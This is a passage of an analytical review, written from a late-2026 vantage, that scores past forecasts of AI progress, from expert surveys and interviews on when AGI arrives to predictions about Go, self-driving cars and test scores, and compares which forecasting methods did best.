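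The writer Martin Ford collected a much wider range of dates for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), in which he asked 23 prominent people in AI for the year by which AGI would be at least 50% likely. Five declined. Of the 18 who answered, only Kurzweil, who said 2029, and Brooks, who said 2200, let him print their names next to their guesses. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) reports that Brooks called Kurzweil's date "nonsense" and expected machines to be only as smart as a mouse by 2029.

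The Verge (2018) gives the average of the 18 guesses as 2099, and journalists usually quote that figure. But the guesses fell into two groups, with four between 2029 and 2040 and the other fourteen between 2068 and 2200. The median was about 2093. All but two of the guesses were either a round number of years away, such as 50 or 100, or a round calendar year, such as 2040 or 2080. This suggests that most of the interviewees were expressing a general sense of "soon", "late in the century" or "not for a very long time".

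Some of them have since changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning who were both in the book, each gave a range of 5 to 20 years in 2023. That range ends in 2043, earlier than 14 of the 18 guesses. Yann LeCun, also in the book, has moved less. In April 2017 he said that machines with human intelligence were still decades away (Castellanos 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). If "decades" means at least two, nobody can confirm his prediction until 2037.

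### Polls of researchers

Polls don't rely on famous names, but their results depend on whom the pollsters ask. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and got replies from 170 of the 549 people they contacted. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a system that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median dates for such a system were 2022 at 10% probability, 2040 at 50% and 2075 at 90%.

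The overall median of 2040 depends a lot on people at two conferences on AGI, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies and whose own median was also 2040. The 29 replies from the hundred most-cited AI researchers had a median of 2050. The response rate was 65% for the AGI group, 29% for the most-cited researchers and 10% for members of the Greek AI association.

Most of the poll can't be scored yet. The date by which respondents gave human-level AI a 10% chance has passed without it, but they gave that outcome a 90% chance. But Müller and Bostrom also asked which lines of research would contribute most, and that answer is now fairly clear. Today's leading systems are neural networks trained on huge datasets with fast chips. About 40% of respondents picked neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets. More respondents (48%) picked cognitive science, the study of how the mind works,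 which has contributed much less.

In the summer of 2018, three researchers at Auburn University surveyed people at three AI conferences, asking about tasks to avoid the vagueness of "human-level". *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports 164 complete responses. Respondents estimated the share of all paid human tasks that AI could do at least as well as a typical person. The median estimates were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. They gave a 50% chance that AI systems would collectively be able to do 90% of paid tasks in 25 years. For a single system that could do 99% of them, the median was 50 years.

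The five-year estimate of 40% was for 2023, but nobody has a list of all paid tasks to check it against. That year, researchers from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that a language model could help American workers do about 15% of their tasks much faster. Helping with a task is easier than doing all of it, so 40% looks too high, even with other kinds of AI added. The respondents' estimates for 2018 itself ranged across the whole scale, so some of their disagreement about the future was really about what AI could already do.

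One answer in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues was clearly wrong. They showed respondents OpenAI's chart of training compute doubling every three and a half months and asked how likely the trend was to last. The combined forecast gave it more than a 75% chance of lasting ten years, but the trend had already begun to fail. When an event doesn't happen, the squared gap between a 75% forecast and the outcome is 0.56.

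People at the conference on human-level AI again gave earlier dates than people at the other two conferences. Adjusted for job, region and sex, their estimates of the time until the 99% system were less than half as long.

The next table compares these polls with others. The figures for 2019 and later come from AI Impacts. The definitions differ, so only large gaps mean much.

| Poll | Respondents | Median year for a 50% chance |
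|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 170 from four groups | 2040 |
| Toby Walsh (published 2018) | 200 AI researchers | 2065 |
| Toby Walsh (published 2018) | 548 readers of an article about a poker program | 2039 |
| 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 164 conference-goers | 2074 |
| 2018, Ford | 18 interviewees | 2093 |
| 2019, Centre for the Governance of AI | 296 machine-learning researchers | 2059 |
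| 2022, AI Impacts | 461 machine-learning researchers | 2060 |
| 2023, AI Impacts | 1,714 AI researchers | 2047 |

In Walsh's survey, laypeople expected human-level AI 26 years earlier than experts did. Experts have been moving towards the laypeople's estimate since ChatGPT came out, and their median date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

### Etzioni's poll and the first decade

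Some sceptics gave only an earliest date for human-level AI, such as "not before 2040". Others said that current methods can't do something, a claim that is disproved as soon as a program built with those methods does it. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, collected denials that included dates.

In March 2016 Etzioni polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who are honoured as long-standing contributors to the field. He asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", which he defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. BioEdge quotes one fellow who wrote: "Way, way, way more than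 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never."

The ten years ended in March 2026 without superintelligence, so the fellows were right. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, which arguably puts it ahead of the best human brains in one field, but the definition requires nearly every field. The fellows deserve only modest credit, because few researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence so soon. The 92.5% of fellows who said it would take more than 25 years or never happen made a riskier claim, which could be proved wrong at any time before March 2041.

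The two polls hardly conflict, though Etzioni presented his result as a rebuttal of Bostrom. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll put even human-level AI in 2050, 34 years after Etzioni asked his question, and superintelligence would come later. A late date also doesn't show that someone is unworried. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, answered "more than 25 years" himself, then wrote a reply with Allan Dafoe in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (December 2014) makes the same point about Bostrom. Its author and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but thought making it safe would take decades of work.

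Etzioni said in Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years. He also cited a contest in which no program had scored 60% on an eighth-grade science test. In 2019 a program from his institute scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in such a test.

Oren Etzioni later proposed watching for "canaries", achievements such as self-driving cars that would give early warning of human-level AI. In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reader objected that the warning would be of little use if human-level AI followed soon after the canaries.

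### Ng on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, made the best-known denial of the period in February 2015. He compared trying to stop AI from turning evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", another problem he saw no reason to work on (Jezebel, *The case against killer robots*). *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* includes more of the interview, in which he said the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away but admitted that he didn't know. A year later, he had shortened the comparison, saying that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Higginbotham 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

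That date is too vague to score, but we can judge Ng's advice that it was "not productive" to work on the problem yet. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worried about this problem, published a way to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of it to build ChatGPT. The work was certainly productive, though a defender of Ng could reply that it made existing products more useful and did little about evil machines.

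In the same interview, Ng said that English–Chinese translation programs had been trained on far more parallel text than anyone could read in a lifetime and were still far worse than human translators. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way. That is probably still true, since language models need vastly more text than a child does, but this difference turned out not to limit how well they translate.

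### What current methods could not do

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, also wrote about translation in a famous essay in *The Atlantic* in January 2018. He argued that Google Translate processed text without understanding it and that good translation was impossible without understanding. One of his test sentences described a couple who owned two of everything, including "his car and her car". French uses the same word for "his" and "her" here, so the program produced the equivalent of "his car and his car", where a human translator would add a phrase to show whose was whose. Current chatbots add it. Hofstadter gave no date, and said he would admit defeat only when a machine passed a much harder test, translating a witty novel into rhyming English verse. Nobody has shown that a machine can do this to his standard. But in a 2023 interview he said that some of his core beliefs were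 collapsing and that he found the speed of progress terrifying.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, made a broader case in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. They took a passage from a children's book in which a boy finds a lost wallet and asks a man whether it is his. The man slaps his pocket. A child understands that he is checking for his wallet and hadn't realised until then that it was missing. No program of 2019 could reliably answer questions about such passages, and Marcus and Davis thought that deep learning alone would not make this possible. In August 2020 they tried similar questions on GPT-3. The model added "You are now dead" to a description of someone who had put a teaspoon of grape juice in a glass of cranberry juice and drunk it.

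Language models, which are still deep learning systems, now handle both examples easily. As a claim about capability, the denial was disproved within about four years. Marcus and Davis have a better defence on reliability, since current models still give confident wrong answers, for instance about difficult medical scans. Marcus also argues that the best systems are no longer deep learning alone, because they write and run ordinary programs to get exact results. He has a point, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on a conventional proof checker to verify every step. But the neural network found the proof, so the change of method was much smaller than the book called for.

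Melanie Mitchell, a former student of Hofstadter's, was more careful. Her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a "barrier of meaning" between AI and people without claiming that machines can never cross it. One of her examples was the Winograd schema, a sentence in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. The best programs she described got about 60% of these right, when guessing gets 50%. By the end of 2019 a program had reached 90%. Davis and Marcus co-wrote a 2022 paper that conceded that programs had beaten the test and argued that it had never measured common sense as well as its designers hoped. If so, sceptics who cited programs' failures on it had been relying on a weak test.

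Mitchell repeated Etzioni's joke that people should take their estimate of the time until human-level AI and double it, triple it and quadruple it. Doubling alone would move Legg's 2011 estimate to 2045.

In May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a computer-vision researcher, wrote on his blog that an AI winter, a period when funding and interest dry up, was "well on its way". He thought deep learning was using ever more computing power for little extra benefit, and he expected self-driving cars to disappoint investors. He compared the winter to a stock-market crash, which is nearly certain to come but impossible to date. A forecast without a date can't be proved wrong, but "well on its way" surely meant less than eight and a half years. He was right about the cars for several years, as the closures of Argo and Cruise show. His view of deep learning proved wrong almost at once, since GPT-3 appeared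 two years later and spending on training has grown several-fold a year since.

Most of these writers described the AI of their day accurately. Programs in 2018 translated without understanding much, and GPT-3 made absurd mistakes. But the writers wrongly inferred that the same methods would keep failing in the same way even with more data and computing power.

### Near, passed or far off

Predicted dates for human-level AI are unusually hard to score because people in late 2026 disagree about whether it has already arrived. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, which can change forecasts by decades. In the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, respondents gave a median of 45 years for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 120 years for the nearly identical milestone of machines that can take over every occupation.

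| Threshold | Used by | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Handles a wide range of subjects and tasks without special training for each | Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig (2023) | Yes |
| Does the mental tasks that people can typically do | Legg | Disputed |
| Does most professions as well as a typical person | Müller and Bostrom | No |
| Does 99% of paid tasks with one system | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | No |
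| Is much smarter than the best people in practically every field | Etzioni's poll | No |

Robots explain much of the gap between these answers. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. An AI that did all of those jobs perfectly, but had no body, would be one of the most important inventions in history and still fall well short of "most professions".

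Any single date for "human-level" AI also depends on which abilities are counted, because they have arrived at different times and in an order few people expected. In 2014 a forecaster could reasonably assume that a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could also fold laundry and read a clock. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, including Bengio and Marcus, tried to measure this unevenness by scoring models on ten abilities of a well-educated adult, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57%, with close to full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

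Those who think AI has reached human level can point out that no person is good at everything either. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared current models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that critics expect perfection from machines but never from people. The case has grown stronger since, because AI agents now often finish a day's programming and have settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations. If most researchers in 2014 had been shown such a system and nothing else, they would probably have called it human-level.

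Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks human-level AI is close but not here yet. Boys Who Cried AI quotes him in 2026 as expecting AGI "maybe around 2030, plus or minus a year". He has said that current systems are too inconsistent and don't keep learning after their training. In Epoch AI's November test, none of the six models did real tasks to the standard expected of an employee, which supports his view.

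LeCun argues that human-level AI will take longer because language models learn about the world from descriptions and so lack a cat's grasp of physical cause and effect. He left Meta to work on a different design. The slow progress of household robots is good evidence for his view, but the results in mathematics are good evidence that a system can go very far without what he thinks is missing.

Marcus has offered a way to settle the matter in advance. In May 2022, after Musk said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 on five tests. Musk would win if AI passed at least three by the end of 2029:

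- follow a film and explain what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk didn't take the bet. With three years left, AI is close to passing the test on proofs and probably not far from passing those on films and novels. The code test is harder because the code must be bug-free, and no robot can cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Musk could therefore have won a bet about general intelligence even if AI still couldn't pass the cooking test.

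## Which ways of reasoning did best

In 2014 Rémi Coulom and Nick Bostrom both predicted that computers would beat the best human Go players in about ten years. Coulom relied on intuition and Bostrom extended a trend in ratings, but it happened about eight years earlier than either expected. Because they answered the same question in the same year, this is the fairest comparison of two ways of reasoning in the period, and neither method did better. Other forecasters mostly answered different questions, so comparisons of their methods are rougher.

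The table lists forecasts with horizons of up to two years first, then three to ten years, then longer. Within each group, capability forecasts come before deployment forecasts. "Early" and "late" mean the event came before or after the forecast date, and the numbers beside them are timing ratios.

| Forecaster and subject | Reasoning the forecaster gave | Years ahead | Type | Result | Early or late |
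|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage, Atari scores | Performance extrapolation | 1 | Capability | 3 of 3 right | Within his ranges |
| Brundage, eight other forecasts | Mostly expert intuition | 1 | Capability | 4 of 8 right | Late (1.8 for Montezuma's Revenge) |
| Waymo, driverless rides for the public | None | Under 1 | Deployment | Missed | Late (3.3) |
| General Motors, robotaxis on a large scale | Performance extrapolation | 2 | Deployment | Missed | Late (at least 2.2) |
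| Musk, complete autonomy | None | 2 | Deployment | Missed | Late (at least 5.3) |
| 2016 survey, folding laundry | Expert intuition | 5.5 | Capability | Unproven | Late (at least 1.9) |
| Hinton, AI better than radiologists at reading scans | Expert intuition, argued from the amount of training data | 5 | Capability | Missed | Late (at least 2.0) |
| Musk, AI vastly smarter than people | Intuition from work at Tesla | 5 | Capability | Missed | Late (at least 1.3) |
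| Coulom, Go | Expert intuition | 10 | Capability | Happened | Early (0.18) |
| Bostrom, Go | Performance extrapolation | 10 | Capability | Happened | Early (0.17) |
| 2016 survey, running 5 km | Expert intuition | 10 | Capability | Happened | On time (1.0) |
| Brockman, growth of training compute | Extrapolation of training compute | 5 | Computing used | Missed | Trend 8,500 times too high |
| Alexander, four items on self-driving vehicles | None | 5 | Deployment | Leaned the right way on all four | – |
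| Ford, high-volume driverless cars | Company target | 5 | Deployment | Missed | Late (at least 1.9) |
| World Economic Forum, machines do half of work tasks | Survey of employers | 5 | Deployment | Missed | About 37%, not 50% |
| Brooks, driverless taxis in ten big US cities | Slow past adoption | 7 | Deployment | Right | About a year after his earliest date |
| Kurzweil in 1999, 105 statements about 2019 | Hardware extrapolation | 20 | Both | About 24% true | Mostly late |
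| 2016 survey, Putnam competition | Expert intuition | 35 | Capability | Happened | Early (0.27) |
| 2016 survey, publishable theorems | Expert intuition | 50 | Capability | Happened | Early (about 0.2) |
| RethinkX, shared driverless cars dominate travel | Fast past adoption | 13 | Deployment | Open | Far behind |
| Brooks, driverless taxis that stop anywhere | Slow past adoption | 14 | Deployment | Wrong | Early (under 0.5) |

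Capabilities that forecasters expected within about five years came late, and most of those they expected in ten years or more came early. This only partly supports the familiar idea that people expect too much soon and too little later, because some of the longer forecasts can't be scored yet. A 35-year forecast from 2016 can have a final timing ratio today only if the event came early, while a five-year forecast has had time to be late. The Go forecasts don't have this problem, because their ten years are over.

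### Extending test scores by a year or two

Over a single year, extrapolation beat intuition in the only record that contains both. Brundage's forecasts from Atari curves had about half the average squared error of his other forecasts. This is weak evidence, though, because the three Atari forecasts nearly count as one.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) studied technology forecasts more widely in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Of the nine attributes they examined, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate and the best at predicting when an event would happen. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, since they produced the most forecasts of events that did happen, whatever the date.

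A 2012 report by Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, written for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, had the same finding about timing, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Open Philanthropy called the report the most exhaustive study of old technology forecasts its reviewer had seen. But Mullins also co-wrote the 2013 paper, and Muehlhauser treats the report as the longer account of the same research, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

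A 2022 forecasting tournament allows a cleaner test because people and simple rules can be compared on the same questions. Its 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

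Those questions also covered weapons and climate technology. Many were about slow changes or unlikely events, which simple rules predict well. A rule of "no change" would have done very badly on AI tests, as the 2025 survey that Epoch AI reviewed shows. The starting scores below include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which raised two of those scores during the survey.

| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
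|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts missed by 10 percentage points on average. Repeating the starting scores would have missed by 30.

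Explanations from a few dozen respondents give some idea of what went wrong with the Cybench forecasts. Some respondents said only that the test looked hard, without extending the trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores for fear of attracting scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, several respondents argued that scores usually rise quickly towards the top once they reach the steep middle of the curve. This method was more sophisticated than extending a straight line, but it produced forecasts that were too high.

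Extending a trend worked less well for predicting revenue. Many respondents seem to have assumed that the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would double or triple, as it had before. The survey listed an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, gives $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion. General Motors' extrapolated date for robotaxis was also wrong.

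Extrapolation may therefore well be the best method for predicting test scores about a year ahead, because several laboratories are trying to raise the same score, they publish results often, and the test stays the same. The same case can't be made for sales or services, and extrapolation had no advantage in the Go forecasts at ten years.

### What trends in computing foretold

Forecasters who used training compute did best when they predicted the quantity they had measured. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law predicted GPT-3's loss well, but it did not predict when models would learn arithmetic.

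Branwen was right that larger models would gain new abilities, but he gave no dates. Cotra's estimate of the largest training run in 2025 was nearly exact, but her date for transformative AI depended far more on her estimate of how much compute it would need.

Trends in computing were a good guide to broad progress, but they didn't show when particular abilities would arrive. Predicting broad progress deserves some credit, because informed people were denying it. Someone who trusted the scaling laws in 2020 would have rightly disagreed with Piekniewski, Marcus and Davis about the limits of deep learning.

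The growth of compute was much harder to predict than the effect of compute on loss, as Brockman's missed forecast shows. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time reflected what a few laboratories had chosen to spend during an unusual period, whereas the scaling law describes how neural networks learn, which doesn't change when a company runs short of money.

Kurzweil had a longer and steadier trend, the price of computing, and tried to forecast much more from it. He used it to predict when translating telephones and virtual reality would arrive and when a machine would pass the Turing test, none of which depends only on the price of chips.

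### Slow adoption as a guide

Brooks argued from how long earlier technologies had taken to spread, and this mostly served him well on cars and household robots.

RethinkX and Brooks both argued from the adoption of earlier technologies, but RethinkX chose ones that had spread quickly, while Brooks chose IPv6, which had spread slowly. Brooks probably chose better because of what he had learned in decades of work on robots, so some of the credit belongs to expert intuition.

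The record only partly supports the common claim that reasoning by analogy with the slow adoption of earlier technologies failed on language and mathematics. ChatGPT spread much faster than Brooks's 20-year rule for software allows, but his prediction of 2025 for chatbots with long-term context was about right.

The mathematics predictions provide almost no test of reasoning from past adoption, because the researchers in the 2016 survey probably weren't using it. Proving a theorem also doesn't require a factory, a permit or paying passengers. The mathematics milestones were entirely about when a system would first do something, and past adoption is little help in predicting that.

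Predictions about capability and deployment also differ in accuracy. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, published the scores of the three science-fiction writers in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He scores all their predictions and, separately, those about technology alone. Subtracting the second group from the first gives the rate for predictions about technology's effects on the economy or culture. The figures leave out ambiguous cases and near misses.

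| Writer | Right about technology alone | Right about its effects on the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three did better on the technology. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on wide reading rather than a count, similarly suggests that past futurists were fairly good at seeing what would become feasible, too optimistic about timing, and poor at guessing which inventions would sell or how they would change society.

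Respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Because the two errors went in opposite directions, there is no simple correction to apply.

### Experts were too early in some fields and too late in others

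Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI progress much too late in mathematics and too early in games, and Hinton expected AI to overtake radiologists years too early. Shifting every expert forecast later, or every one earlier, would have made some of these forecasts worse.

Participants in the 2022 tournament made errors in both directions. They underestimated AI's scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The specialists gave probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that AI achieved, and the superforecasters gave 9%, 7% and 20%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the specialists gave 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

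Both the specialists and the superforecasters expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $3.50 from specialists and $4.50 from superforecasters. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when the specialists had expected 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000.

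In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The likely reason for their optimism, which AI Impacts also gave for surveys, is that people who expect a field to advance are more likely to join it. Whether that optimism makes their forecasts more or less accurate depends on whether the field speeds up. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

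Software may be easier to predict than machinery, whichever generation of experts makes the forecasts. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Statements about sensing, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti also cite a study by Richard Albright of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field.

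Albright's explanation was that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. Kott and Perconti consider the reasons far from obvious. The split resembles the one between proving theorems and doing laundry, but robotics itself may not explain it, because Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and forecasts about autonomous or robotic technologies were both more accurate than average. They also found that forecasters were as likely to predict a date that was too late as one that was too early.

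### How one forecast can be both right and wrong

Kott and Perconti report 76% accuracy for military forecasts at horizons of more than 20 years. They say Fye and colleagues found that 14% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of 11 years or more, and 38–39% at shorter ones. The two teams used different rules, so the gap probably doesn't mean that military forecasters were five times as accurate as others.

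Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. By that rule, Bostrom's ten-year forecast for Go failed, because the win came in 2016 and the rule required it to fall between 2021 and 2027. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology was ready by 2020. Under a rule like that, "a computer will beat the champion by 2024" is true, and so is "AI will match the best Putnam entrants by 2051".

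Their rule also didn't require adoption. It was enough for a working system to have passed its tests, to be on sale anywhere in the world, or to be in experimental use. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, still describe the accuracy as "respectably high". That is fair for an army deciding what research to pay for, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can predict the year a technology will arrive.

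By the stricter rule, the forecasters in the table did badly. Thirteen rows give a timing ratio for a forecast with a definite date, and only the forecast about running has a ratio between 0.7 and 1.3, although Musk's claim about AI vastly smarter than people could still fall in that range if it comes true by January 2027. But the table includes many forecasts that are well known because they failed, so this doesn't show that AI forecasters are worse than others.

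### Big ideas and detailed knowledge

In Luu's 2022 comparison of futurists, those who applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every subject did badly. None of the futurists whose predictions were precise enough to score got more than 10% right. People with deep knowledge of one industry did better. The programmer Steve Yegge, for example, got about half of his predictions about software right.

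Luu took the futurists from a list on Wikipedia but chose the successful forecasters from memory, and admits that this could bias the result. Yegge also mostly made predictions five to ten years ahead in his own field, while many of the futurists made predictions decades ahead in several fields. The difference in time horizons could explain a good part of the gap in accuracy.

The short-range AI forecasts fit Luu's conclusion, since Brundage did best on the subject he knew well. Knowledge helped less over longer periods, as Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows.

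Karnofsky judges past forecasters less harshly. Among predictions with clear results, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%, and most of these predictions looked at least 30 years ahead. He calls Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". In his view, people often get 40–50% of interesting predictions right but look foolish because they stated them with great confidence. He thinks past forecasters were mainly overconfident, rather than having nothing useful to say.

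The three writers' records differ far more on the predictions that Arb's graders rated as difficult. Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein 1 of 17.

Luu objects that Karnofsky drops near misses instead of counting them as misses, and that some of the "correct" predictions are too vague to score. Even if every ambiguous case and near miss counts as wrong, the overall rates are 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein, still several times higher than those of Luu's futurists. The rest of the gap must come from the choice of predictions and how strictly each grader read them, or from real differences between the forecasters.

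Karnofsky's evidence also gives some reason to doubt that having a theory of the future improves predictions. The three novelists mostly gave little or no reasoning, but as far as their scores can be compared, they did better than Kurzweil, who applied one theory to everything.

### Whether reasons or expertise changed the dates

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) sorted predictions of human-level AI by whether they relied on causal models, trends extended without a causal model, comparison with similar cases, philosophical arguments, or the authority of experts or non-experts. Their finding that experts' predicted dates looked like everyone else's came from misreading this classification.

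Grace (2016) points out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had accidentally compared 62 predictions that rested on expert authority with 33 that rested on something else. The dates in the two groups looked much alike. Taken at face value, this means giving an argument or a model made little difference to the date a person chose.

Grace doubts that the result is very meaningful. The same people appear in both groups because they explained their reasoning on one occasion and not on another, and Kurzweil's predicted date doesn't change much whether or not he mentions hardware. The comparison also doesn't measure whether the predictions were right.

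The forecaster's field made a clearer difference. In Armstrong's corrected figures, 8% of AGI researchers' predictions were for more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23% for other AI researchers, 20% for futurists and 50% for everyone else. These are small samples of people who often knew one another. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a similar collection came from the first generation of AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

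Better evidence now suggests that expertise helps, at least over a few years. In the 2022 tournament, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the 3rd percentile and the 50th. Armstrong and Sotala may well be right that predicting when human-level AI will arrive is a task that doesn't suit experts, but experts could still be better than laypeople at predicting next year's test scores.

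Skill at short-run questions may also be a poor guide to skill at long-run ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

### Other explanations for the differences

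The advantage that Fye and colleagues found for quantitative methods could be due largely to the questions those methods were used on. Forecasters choose to extrapolate when they have the data, and a subject with years of regular measurements is usually easier to predict by any method. Experts tend to get the questions that lack such data. Muehlhauser notes that very few studies have a design that can separate a method's effect from other causes, and he does not find the random baseline in Fye and colleagues' study convincing.

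It is also hard to separate the effects of method from those of motive. The worst misses in the table came from companies that were selling cars or raising money, and the best short-range results came from a policy researcher with nothing to sell. Nobody has a comparable set of honest, careful forecasts by carmakers or of self-interested forecasts about Atari. General Motors might have missed its 2019 target because extrapolation doesn't work for robotaxis, or because it picked the most flattering rate of progress to extrapolate.

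The labels in the table also simplify the reasoning, since even Kurzweil and Cotra combined their calculations with judgement. Armstrong and Sotala describe one of Kurzweil's laws as a mixture of comparison, causal model and trend, and say its accuracy rests mainly on his authority.

Graders' choices can change a score as much as a different forecasting method can, as the disputes over Brooks's claims and the 2016 survey show. Kott and Perconti's result is 76% if they average the marks, 81% if they count every statement that was at least half true, and 89% if they count every statement that pointed to a promising line of research.

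The tables also have far more rows than independent results. The car companies' missed dates share a cause, so they are closer to one failure than to a dozen. The mathematics results that came earlier than predicted also share a cause. A single surprise in either field could therefore make one way of reasoning look much better than another.

The 2022 tournament avoids several of these problems because all participants answered the same questions under the same rules, and the organisers scored them the same way. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.
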